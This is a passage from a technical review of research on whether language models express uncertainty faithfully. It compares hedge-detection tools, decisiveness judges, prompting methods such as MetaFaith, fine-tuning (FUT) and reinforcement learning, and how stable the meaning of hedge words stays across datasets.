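They checked the extraction against 300 samples that they had labelled by hand. About 97% of the phrases it extracted were hedges according to their labels (a precision of 0.97), and it missed none of the hedges they had labelled (a recall of 1.0).

These are excellent figures, but the sentences were fairly easy because the models that wrote them were told to use at most one hedge per sentence. When the researchers removed that instruction for three models, they reported averages of about 1.0 to 1.4 hedges per sentence, so sentences with two would have been more common.

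The figures also depend on what the researchers counted as a hedge. Their prompt treats "it's clear that" and "I know for a fact" as hedges, although both express confidence. In one printed example, GPT-5 says that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, and the tool records "often" as a hedge even though it limits the claim itself rather than expressing doubt about it. The prompt is also inconsistent in one place, where it forbids extracting phrases that mention "information" but gives a worked example that extracts "based on the available information".

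### Scoring decisiveness

Faithfulness scores require a decisiveness rating for each claim. To produce these ratings, Liu and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0 Flash and a prompt after comparing ratings from seven models and several prompts with human ratings in two tests.

For the first test, they took 300 short answers to PopQA questions and rewrote each to include a hedge from a survey of how people interpret probability phrases. They then correlated the judge's scores with each hedge's average survey rating. The second test used 800 texts of various lengths for which Ghafouri and colleagues had collected human ratings. Liu and Cohan later ran eight judges on the same 800 texts. Eikema and colleagues tested GPT-5 on answers from a model they had trained to hedge.

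| Study | Judge | Texts | Human ratings | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 300 short answers with added hedges | Survey average for each hedge | 0.665 | 0.643 |
| Liu and colleagues | Yona and colleagues' original method | The same 300 answers | The same | 0.210 | 0.063 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 800 texts of various lengths | Average rating of each text | 0.680 | 0.663 |
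| Liu and Cohan | GPT-5 | The same 800 texts | The same | 0.554 | 0.534 |
| Eikema and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 short answers from their trained model | The researchers' own labels | Not given | 0.92 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. The judge's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.680 with the human ratings, so they account for about 46% of the variation in those ratings. The original method's scores, with a correlation of 0.210, account for about 4%, which is a reason for caution about the early faithfulness results.

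The 0.92 does not show that GPT-5 is the best judge. On the 800 texts, its Spearman correlation was only 0.534, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better. The tests differ in at least three ways:

- **Texts.** Eikema and colleagues had trained their model to use nine phrases from a fixed scale, such as "likely" and "almost impossible". Recognising the phrase was most of the task. The 800 texts covered several subjects and many were longer.
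- **Scales.** Eikema and colleagues labelled answers by the probability that each phrase conveys, whereas Liu and colleagues asked their judge about assertiveness. The two can diverge, since "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1908" is a very assertive sentence that gives 1908 a probability near zero.
- **Annotators.** The researchers themselves labelled the 100 answers. For the 800 texts, the ratings were averages over several people. Nobody rated the 300 rewritten answers, because the survey had asked only about the hedges.

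The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash may also be slightly flattering, because Liu and colleagues used the same tests to choose it.

Judges do better on averages than on single texts. Liu and Cohan scored 110 sentences for each of 16 common hedges and compared each hedge's average score with its median human rating. "Likely" averaged 0.71 against a human median of 0.70, and the largest difference was 0.08, for "probably not". But an average over 110 sentences can be accurate even if many individual scores are not.

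Faithfulness scores also depend on a judge that decides whether sampled answers conflict, and this judge seems more reliable than the decisiveness ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with human labels on 98% of 300 examples in Liu and Cohan's check, and GPT-5 was right on 92 of 100 pairs in Eikema and colleagues' check. Errors in faithfulness scores are therefore more likely to come from the decisiveness ratings, at least for replies that give a single answer.

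### Counting options

"1908 or 1912" contains no hedge, so a detector for lists has to count possible answers instead. A judge model can do this by extracting every candidate answer from a reply and deciding which ones compete with each other. The second step is harder, because a reply can name two things without offering two options:

- "1908, not 1912" offers one option and rejects the other.
- "York, in England" names a city and the country that contains it.
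- "Burma, or Myanmar" gives two names for one country.
- "Some records say 1908 and others 1912, so I can't tell" mentions two years but offers neither as the answer.

A detector can also mistake a list of jointly true answers for a list of alternatives. Liu and Cohan print a GPT-5 reply that names, with a hedge, J.J. Abrams and Damon Lindelof as the writers of the first episode of *Lost*. A tool that counted names would wrongly treat the list as a further sign of doubt. Checking for "and" or "or" is not enough, since "The candidates are 1908 and 1912" uses "and" to list alternatives. The judge also has to consider whether the question allows both answers to be true, as it does for an episode's writers but not for the year a bridge opened.

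Existing tools handle parts of this task. The judge that Yona and colleagues used splits an either-or sentence into two claims. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use GPT-6 Luna to decide whether a reply that their other software cannot parse gives an answer at all. Under Luna's instructions, "Possibly York or Bath" counts as an answer, but a reply that names York, Bath and Paris only to explain why the model cannot choose does not. Luna's labels matched human labels on 59 of 60 replies. But Luna gives "York" and "Possibly York or Bath" the same label, so the label does not show how many options a reply offers.

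Testing a tool that counts the options in an answer requires a sample with plenty of lists. In Eikema and colleagues' data, almost every answer made a single claim, so a tool that always chose "one option" could be about 98% accurate without detecting any lists.

### Placing dates and places in a hierarchy

Less specific answers are easiest to detect when the possible answers form a natural hierarchy. Ellinger and Groh built parsers for questions about when and where well-known people were born and died, and used them on answers from four models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters.

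The date parser uses fixed rules to find the event's date, assign it a level and work out every broader date it implies. From 14 March 1879, it derives March 1879, spring 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. It also has levels for the early, middle and late parts of a century, so it could place "early in the twentieth century" between a decade and a full century. The parser made no mistakes in a check of 25 answers, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 11%.

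Interpreting place names requires outside knowledge, because the word "Munich" doesn't indicate that the city is in Bavaria. A small language model extracts the locations linked to the event. Software then looks them up in Wikidata, a public database, and adds the region, country and continent. If the locations conflict, it keeps what they share. One sample reply gives a woman's birthplace first as North Rhine-Westphalia and then as Munich, which is in a different German state, so the software keeps only Germany.

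This process makes more mistakes. In one audit, extraction and lookup were both correct for 36 of 40 replies, and in a later one for 21 of 25. A review of the saved results led to corrections that affected 442 replies. For Gemma 4 31B, the corrections reversed whether the original model or the one trained to adjust its specificity scored higher on places. All four lookup errors in the first audit were in replies from the original models. The trained models tended to write shorter replies, which may be easier to parse, so parsing errors can look like an effect of training.

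Neither parser can evaluate conflicting alternatives. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that "either A or B" may contain useful information, but they class it as non-evaluable. Such a reply still counts in the results, because their scoring rule gives 0 to a reply with no answer, a positive score to a correct one and −1 to anything else. The judge counts "Possibly York or Bath" as an answer, so it would get −1 even if the person was born in York. A model that listed alternatives would therefore score worse than one that always said "I don't know".

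### Comparing answers without a hierarchy

Many answers have no obvious place in a hierarchy, so Ellinger and Groh asked GPT-6 Luna which of two answers to the same question was more specific. The model could also reply that the two were equally specific, that they could not be ranked, or that at least one was an abstention.

They also tested Granuscore, a measure they developed with two colleagues. Granuscore scores how general a text's terms are, without using a reference answer or a predefined hierarchy. It aims to measure generality separately from the amount of detail. For example, adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" adds detail but doesn't make "skateboarder" or "competition" more specific. Comparing the scores of two answers indicates which is more general.

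Two people labelled 200 pairs independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means that it is perfect.

| Comparison | Pairs | Agreement | Kappa |
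|---|---|---|---|
| The two people, before discussion | 200 | 68.0% | 0.55 |
| Judge model and final labels | 200 | 73.5% | 0.62 |
| Judge model and final labels | 162 | 75.3% | 0.57 |
| Granuscore with word count, and final labels | 162 | 69.8% | 0.48 |
| Word count alone, and final labels | 162 | 64.2% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore alone, and final labels | 162 | 58.0% | 0.26 |

The 162 pairs are those that the two people thought could be ranked or were equally specific. Granuscore was tested only on these pairs, so its 0.26 should be compared with the judge's 0.57 on the same pairs, not with the judge's headline figure of 0.62. People called 80 of the 162 pairs equally specific, so a tool that always gave that answer would have agreed with them 49% of the time. Granuscore alone agreed with them only nine percentage points more often than that.

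The judge's kappa of 0.62 measures its agreement with labels that the two people had settled on after discussion, while the kappa of 0.55 between the two people compares their independent opinions. The judge's higher kappa therefore does not show that it is more reliable than a person.

Surprisingly, word count did better than Granuscore, but the result may not hold for other answers. Each pair matched an original model's answer with one from its trained version, and the trained versions tended to give shorter, coarser answers. In the bridge example, however, the coarser answer, "Early in the twentieth century", has five words and "1908" has one. Under the final formula, the longer answer's Granuscore would have to be about 29 points higher for the combined measure to classify it as coarser. That gap is more than two and a half times the standard deviation of the Granuscore differences in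 the sample.

These comparisons use only the first sentence of each answer, to limit the influence of length. If a model writes "The bridge opened in 1908. Some records say 1912", the judge receives only the first sentence, without the conflicting date.

### Replies that the tools misread

The published rules for three of these tools would probably give the following results for some versions of the bridge reply.

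| Reply | Hedges on the word list | Hedges extracted by the judge | Level from the date parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it was 1908" | 0 | "I think" | Year |
| "It was probably 1908" | 1 | "Probably" | Year |
| "It was May 1908" | 1 | None | Month |
| "As of my last update, 1908" | 0 | None | Year |
| "1908 or 1912" | 0 | None | Non-evaluable |
| "Early in the twentieth century" | 0 | None | Part of a century |
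| "Most likely 1908, possibly 1912" | 2 | Two, so the sentence is discarded | Non-evaluable |

Whether "As of my last update" is a hedge depends on the question, so a tool that reads only the sentence cannot tell. In their prompt, Liu and Cohan tell the judge not to extract phrases that mention dates or a knowledge base, and they give "As of 2022, the answer was no" as an example with no hedge. This rule suits questions whose answers change over time, but it would miss the hedge in a reply about a fixed fact, such as the year an old bridge was built.

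Polite wording causes the opposite error. "You might want to apologise" softens advice, and "You could have told her" is a mild criticism. The word list would count a hedge in both, though neither expresses doubt about a fact. This matters for explanations of moral verdicts, where advice and criticism are common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded "would" and "should" because they often express obligations or hypothetical situations, but kept "might" and "could".

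Sentences with several hedges are hard to score because the number of hedges is a poor guide to their strength. "It might possibly have been 1908" has two hedges on the word list and "There is a slim chance it was 1908" has none, though the second sounds at least as doubtful. Liu and Cohan avoid the problem by discarding sentences with more than one hedge, but this also removes "Most likely 1908, possibly 1912", where each hedge applies to a different year. The date parser cannot evaluate this reply either, even though it contains more information about the model's uncertainty than any other reply in the table.

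## Experiments on getting models to hedge faithfully

Without special instructions, the models in these experiments rarely hedged, and the few hedges they produced did not reliably indicate which answers were doubtful. Asking for hedges helps a little, and training helps more. The best scores so far come from training a model to give a confidence number for each sentence and having a second model put the numbers into words.

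### Hedging without instructions

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models with a standard prompt that asked for a full answer in at most one sentence and did not mention uncertainty. They report that none of the models expressed uncertainty, although even the highest average confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8. The cMFG scores on PopQA and Natural Questions ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, about what a model gets if it never hedges.

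*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found some unprompted hedging. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was a real but weak sign of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. A randomly chosen wrong answer sounded less sure than a randomly chosen right one with a probability of 0.56 (counting ties as half), barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

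The same experiment included questions that left out something needed to answer them, such as which person or event they were about. Models had to guess what these questions referred to, and their answers were wrong 52.0% of the time. But they hedged wrong answers to these questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information first.

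### Asking for hedges

The obvious remedy is to ask. Yona and colleagues added an instruction that a model should, if uncertain, "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". In another version they also included four sample answers, two confident ones that the model was sure of and two hedged ones that it was not. The cMFG scores on PopQA were:

| Prompt | Gemini Nano | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
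|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Request to hedge | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Request with sample answers | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The sample answers helped both GPT models but wiped out Gemini Ultra's gain. On Natural Questions, no prompt raised any model above 0.59.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. The models ranged from small open ones, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four requests to express it. No single wording was best overall. The researchers chose the best request separately for each model and dataset after seeing the scores, so the second range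 is somewhat inflated.

They also report a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, with Spearman coefficients between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.65) and an early training stage of Tulu 3 8B (0.40). These coefficients compare averages for whole datasets. They show that most models did not hedge more on the datasets where they were less consistent, but they do not directly measure whether hedges matched confidence from one answer to the next.

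More elaborate requests added little. The researchers tried 12 strategies on five models, including step-by-step instructions, personas, promised rewards and permission to use filler words. The best strategies raised a model's average by about 0.08 over a simple request to hedge, and none worked well for every model and dataset.

### Calibration methods that lowered the scores

Liu and colleagues also tested three methods that other researchers had designed to make confidence match accuracy. They applied each one to four models on four datasets, together with the simple request to hedge.

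| Method | How it works | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| None | Simple request to hedge | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | Rescales confidence with one number fitted to test questions | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | Prompts the model to state facts and reflect before giving its confidence | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance | Estimates confidence mainly from the words that matter most to the meaning | 0.10 to 0.17 |

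Temperature scaling made little difference on average, raising the score in eight of the 16 combinations and lowering it in five. The other two methods lowered it sharply in every combination. The paper concludes that calibration methods can harm faithfulness.

The size of the fall is hard to trust because most of the scores for these two methods are below 0.25, roughly the minimum for single-claim answers when no bin is empty. Shifting Attention to Relevance estimates confidence and does not rewrite answers. Its estimates probably fell into a few bins, and the empty bins counted as zeros. The results do show that these confidence estimates cannot simply replace resampling in the faithfulness formula, but they are weaker evidence that the methods made models' wording worse.

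### MetaFaith

The first of three more ambitious remedies, MetaFaith, still relies on prompting. Liu and colleagues based it on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It works as follows:

1. Choose a strategy. One tells the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty. A third adds examples of hedging language to that description.
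2. Give the strategy to a strong model, which writes a set of instructions based on it. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected 20 versions for each strategy.
3. Put one version in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question.
4. Ask the question along with a simple request to hedge.

The third strategy worked best. Across the ten datasets, it raised average cMFG by as much as 0.30 over a prompt that didn't mention uncertainty and 0.24 over the simple request. The largest relative gain was 61%. Human annotators compared MetaFaith's answers with those from the simple request, and MetaFaith's had a win rate of 83%.

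The researchers then removed the description of the model's self-awareness but kept the hedging examples. The table gives the results on PopQA, averaged over the two models that wrote the instructions.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
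| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The description of self-awareness clearly helps, but between half and four fifths of the gain comes from showing the model how to hedge. It is therefore unclear how much the models improved at recognising their own uncertainty. A model could also score 0.75 by giving every answer the same moderate hedge, so GPT-4o-Mini's score alone does not show that its hedges varied with its confidence.

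### Reasoning models

MetaFaith's gains did not carry over to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on difficult mathematics, science and legal questions. They scored each reasoning step for decisiveness and compared that score with three estimates of the model's confidence, based on word probabilities, internal activations, and resampling the step ten times.

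Their summary score is a variant of cMFG called cMFG*, which avoids the problem of empty bins. It puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. The score therefore reflects only the confidence levels that the model uses, so the 0.5 baseline for cMFG does not apply. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scored about 0.9 on olympiad mathematics because it was nearly always confident and nearly always sounded confident.

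MetaFaith's instructions improved the reasoning models' accuracy but left their average cMFG* almost unchanged, whichever estimate of confidence the researchers used. Reasoning training itself made hedging less faithful. After training on two million worked solutions, Llama 3.1 8B had learned to write hesitations and self-corrections, and its decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence, estimated from activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89, and its cMFG* score fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

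These scores describe the model's reasoning, which readers may never see. A "wait" there can lead the model to recheck a step, which is different from hedging a final answer. The results also depended on how confidence was estimated. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence based on resampling. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites two earlier studies as evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, so whether they do remains an open question.

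### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues train the model to hedge by showing it its own answers with suitable hedges added. They call the method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, or FUT:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times. They used 5,654 questions from PopQA.
2. Estimate the model's confidence in each answer from the other nine.
3. Look up the hedge for that level of confidence on a fixed scale, which they based on a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues of how people interpret such phrases.
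4. Add the hedge to the answer.
5. Train the model to produce the hedged answers.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the hedges depend only on the model's consistency. It keeps all the sampled answers, including the rare ones, so that training changes how the model words its answers but not how often it gives each one. In the bridge example, the training data would contain twelve answers with 1908 described as likely, six with 1912 described as unlikely and two with 1920 described as impossible.

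FUT raised the cMFG of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA when the hedge was written into the sentence itself. The model also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, although it had not trained on either. Replacing the scale with a different set of phrases, such as "maybe" and "good chance", gave 0.80. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions to match the new phrases, so the result shows that a model can learn another scale, but not that readers would interpret the two scales equally well.

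The paper reports an accuracy loss of 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the original model under a standard prompt. The original model was more accurate when asked to hedge, so the loss compared with that result is larger, at 1.8 to 6.9 points.

A more practical problem is what the trained model tells its users. These are the hedges in its 932 test answers on PopQA:

| Confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
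|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely | 6.4% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely | 3.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.90 to 1 | Certain | 1.8% |

More than half the time, the model named an answer and called it impossible or almost impossible. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The reply is faithful because the model's confidence in Elsley is also low. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know who the director was, because it only names someone who probably wasn't. The accuracy check doesn't detect this problem, because it would have counted the reply as correct if Elsley had been the director.

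### Hedges inside the sentence and after it

Eikema and colleagues also tested whether the position of the hedge matters. In one version of FUT, a second model rewrote each answer to include the hedge ("It is likely that the bridge opened in 1908"). In the other, they left the answer unchanged and added a short sentence after it ("The bridge opened in 1908. It is likely."). Both versions used the same claim and scale, so the comparison isolates the form of the hedge fairly well.

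| Model | Standard prompt | Request to hedge | Trained, hedge after the answer | Trained, hedge in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Putting the hedge within the sentence worked better than putting it after the answer for all three models. For Tulu 3, training with the hedge after the answer was no better than asking for hedges. The advantage of putting the hedge within the sentence was smaller on the other two datasets, where OLMo 2 13B gained 0.02 and 0.03.

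The researchers suggest that woven-in hedges are more natural and so easier to learn. Their error analysis also raises the possibility that the judge model has trouble with appended hedges. About a fifth of the answers with appended hedges had faithfulness scores below 0.5, compared with a twentieth of the others. Of these low-scoring answers, 72% ended with "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible". Yet many had improved on the original model's plain answer. An answer can improve on a decisive one and still score below 0.5 only if it sounds much too confident, which is odd for an answer labelled impossible. The judge may have given more weight to the flat statement than to the hedge that followed it. A human reader might do the same, or might find the two contradictory.

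### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

FUT sets the hedges in its training examples before training starts. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* points out that fixed examples pose a difficulty because the right amount of doubt depends on what the model currently knows, which training can change. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores answers the model produces during training and makes the better ones more likely.

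Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use this approach in two stages. The lead author also led the work on MetaFaith. In the first stage, the model learns to state its confidence as a number:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives each sentence a confidence score.
2. A program estimates the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence by resampling.
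3. Each answer earns a reward, mainly for scores that match intrinsic confidence, but also for correctness, calibration and the right format.
4. The model predicts how faithful its own scores are.
5. Training reinforces the answers with above-average rewards, and gives extra weight to faithful ones whose faithfulness the model predicted well.

Steps 4 and 5 are the new part. Let G be the share of sentences whose confidence score is close enough to intrinsic confidence, and P the model's prediction of that share. The accuracy of the prediction is:

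Z = 1 − (P − G)²

If an answer is more faithful than its group's average, the method multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose an answer gives 1908 as the bridge's opening year with a confidence of 0.6, which matches the model's intrinsic confidence, so G is 1. If the model predicted 0.9, Z is 0.99 and the multiplier is 1.99. If it predicted 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the multiplier is 1.36. Since the multiplier is never below 1, a faithful answer with a poor prediction still ranks above an unfaithful one on this part of the reward.

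The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions. To pick them, they had the model rate how well its hedges matched its confidence on each question, then took the 1,000 rated highest and the 1,000 rated lowest.

In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the scores, so the trained model doesn't have to choose them. Flash-Lite can adapt the hedges to a particular audience or style without further training.

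The table shows average cMFG* and accuracy over ten datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: cMFG* | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With the extra weight, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
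| With the extra weight, as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The full method did best on both models. Training on any of three other datasets instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. The two older methods look weaker here than in their own papers, and FUT lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 17 points. This may be partly because the ten datasets include long mathematical answers, whereas FUT was designed for short factual ones.

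The paper's headline gain of 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning is for Qwen3, which scored 0.83 compared with 0.51. The gain is so large because ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3 slightly worse, with a score of only 0.20 on one dataset. For Llama, the gain was 9%. All ten scores for the original Llama are identical to those the MetaFaith paper reports for the same model with that paper's best requests to hedge. The MetaFaith paper used cMFG, so Llama's improvement from 0.60 to 0.84 may mix two metrics.

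A constant hedge can score well on cMFG* too. If a model's confidence is spread over a range of width w, a hedge in the middle of that range scores 1 − w/4, which is 0.75 for the full range and 0.85 for a range of 0.6. But Liu, Caciularu and colleagues plotted stated confidence against intrinsic confidence on PopQA and found that the trained models did about equally well at every level, which a constant hedge could not do. FUT and the original models did poorly when confidence was low.

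The paper also tested three larger commercial models with MetaFaith prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. All three came out before the second half of 2026, so newer models may score differently. The results suggest that greater ability had not been enough to make models hedge faithfully by then, since GPT-5 was far more accurate than the trained Llama model (69% against 41%) but much less faithful.

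### Whether models learn to detect their own uncertainty

A model could score highly by following a simple rule. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* warns that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without detecting its own uncertainty. This rule would work well on PopQA, where obscure subjects are common and models' answers about them tend to vary.

The tests on other datasets make the simplest version of this explanation less likely, because a rule about obscure names would not help much with mathematics problems, where the reinforcement learning method scored at least 0.82. The models could still have learned several rules, one for each kind of question. A stronger test would change what a model has learned about a subject while keeping the questions the same, then check whether its hedges changed too.

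### Words and numbers

Eikema and colleagues compared hedges with a numerical version of FUT. They added a small component to OLMo 2 13B that predicts confidence from the model's internal activations after the model has read the question and answer. The prediction does not appear in the model's reply. The numerical version scored 0.81 on PopQA, against 0.78 for woven-in hedges, and 0.78 on both other datasets, against 0.76 and 0.77. These differences are small, and the numerical version had the advantage of not needing a judge model to interpret its output. Its predictions also avoided extremes, and none exceeded 0.8 in the PopQA test.

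The reinforcement learning experiment also suggests that once a model has a good confidence score, putting that score into words loses little faithfulness. Converting the trained model's numbers into hedges lowered average faithfulness by 0.02 for Llama and not at all for Qwen3.

Without such training, stated numbers can be less well calibrated than hedges. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, Terranova and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave to the answer options were best calibrated, followed by resampling, then hedges, then stated numbers. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers but worsened that of option probabilities and resampling. Their comparison concerns correctness, whereas the other two concern consistency, so the results do not conflict. Together they suggest that training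 matters more than whether a model uses words or numbers.

### What "explicitly" means in Guo and colleagues' paper

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use "explicitly" to mean that the model reports its uncertainty in its output, so that other software does not have to infer it from word probabilities or internal activations. They train models to do this either with a confidence score after the answer or with a special marker, `<uncertain>`, during the reasoning. Both count as explicit in the sense used here, although the marker flags a point in the reasoning and need not attach to any particular claim. The paper does not compare hedges with lists or coarser answers, although its title sounds like an argument for hedges.

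For the confidence score, the reward is 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong, where p is the stated confidence. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected reward is:

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence equals its real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, it can expect 0.36 for saying 60% and 0.20 for saying 100%. Training reduced expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate comparison on five sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Asking the untrained model whether its answer was true reduced that share to 39.7%, and training on examples reduced it to about 8% but made the answers less accurate.

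For the marker, the rewards are:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If q is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected reward is 7q − 2 without the uncertainty marker and 3.5q with it. Including the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. Because the marker is a yes-or-no signal, the model should ideally use it whether its chance of being right is 55% or 5%. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers across six datasets came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Average accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that may reflect better formatting, because the untrained model wrote a final answer line only 59% of the time and the trained one almost always did.

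Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when the model should look up information before answering again.

| Method | Questions with a lookup | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always look up | 100% | 28.4% |
| Trained confidence score | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |
| Untrained confidence score | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| Untrained marker | 3.5% | 20.5% |

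Training also changes how the models answer, so better-timed lookups may not explain the whole improvement. The untrained models rarely signalled uncertainty and did worse than a model that never looked anything up, so asking for an explicit signal was not enough to make the signal useful.

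## Whether a given hedge stands for a steady level of confidence

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be informative. Suppose it wrote "perhaps" only before answers that it gave 90% of the time. Most readers would underestimate its confidence in those answers, and the model would get a poor faithfulness score. But anyone who knew the pattern could correct for it, and software could do so with a table converting each hedge into a number. The table would be reliable only if "perhaps" stood for about 90% on every kind of question. In the models tested so far, a hedge's meaning is fairly stable within one set of questions but often changes between sets, especially when one is harder than the other.

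### Two measures of what a hedge stands for

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measure how often answers with a given hedge are right. They call this "marker confidence", but "marker accuracy" is a clearer name:

marker accuracy = correct answers containing the hedge / all answers containing the hedge

In one example, GPT-4o described 31 of its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions as "fairly certain". Twenty of those answers were right, an accuracy of about 65%.

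Liu and Cohan, who belong to a separate team, use consistency in place of correctness. Their measure is called marker internal confidence:

marker internal confidence = total intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing the hedge / number of those sentences

Both teams calculate their measure separately for each model and dataset. Suppose a model writes "probably" in four answers with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and two of those answers are correct. "Probably" then has a marker accuracy of 0.5 and a marker internal confidence of 0.6. Marker accuracy relates to calibration, and marker internal confidence relates to faithfulness. Neither measure depends on how people interpret "probably".

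### Marker accuracy across datasets

Liu, Zong and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. Each model had to begin its answer with a letter or with yes or no, then add exactly one hedge. The researchers calculated the accuracy of each hedge on one group of questions and used it as the model's confidence whenever the same hedge appeared in another group. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of each approach.

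| Model | Hedges, converted with the same dataset | Hedges, converted with another dataset | Stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.106 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Average of all seven | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 |

The results for the same dataset make hedges look better than they are. Even a model that wrote "likely" before every answer would have an ECE close to zero, because the conversion would replace the word with the model's overall accuracy. The stated numbers had no such correction. The results for another dataset better test whether a hedge has a steady meaning, and there the hedges did slightly worse than the numbers for six of the seven models.

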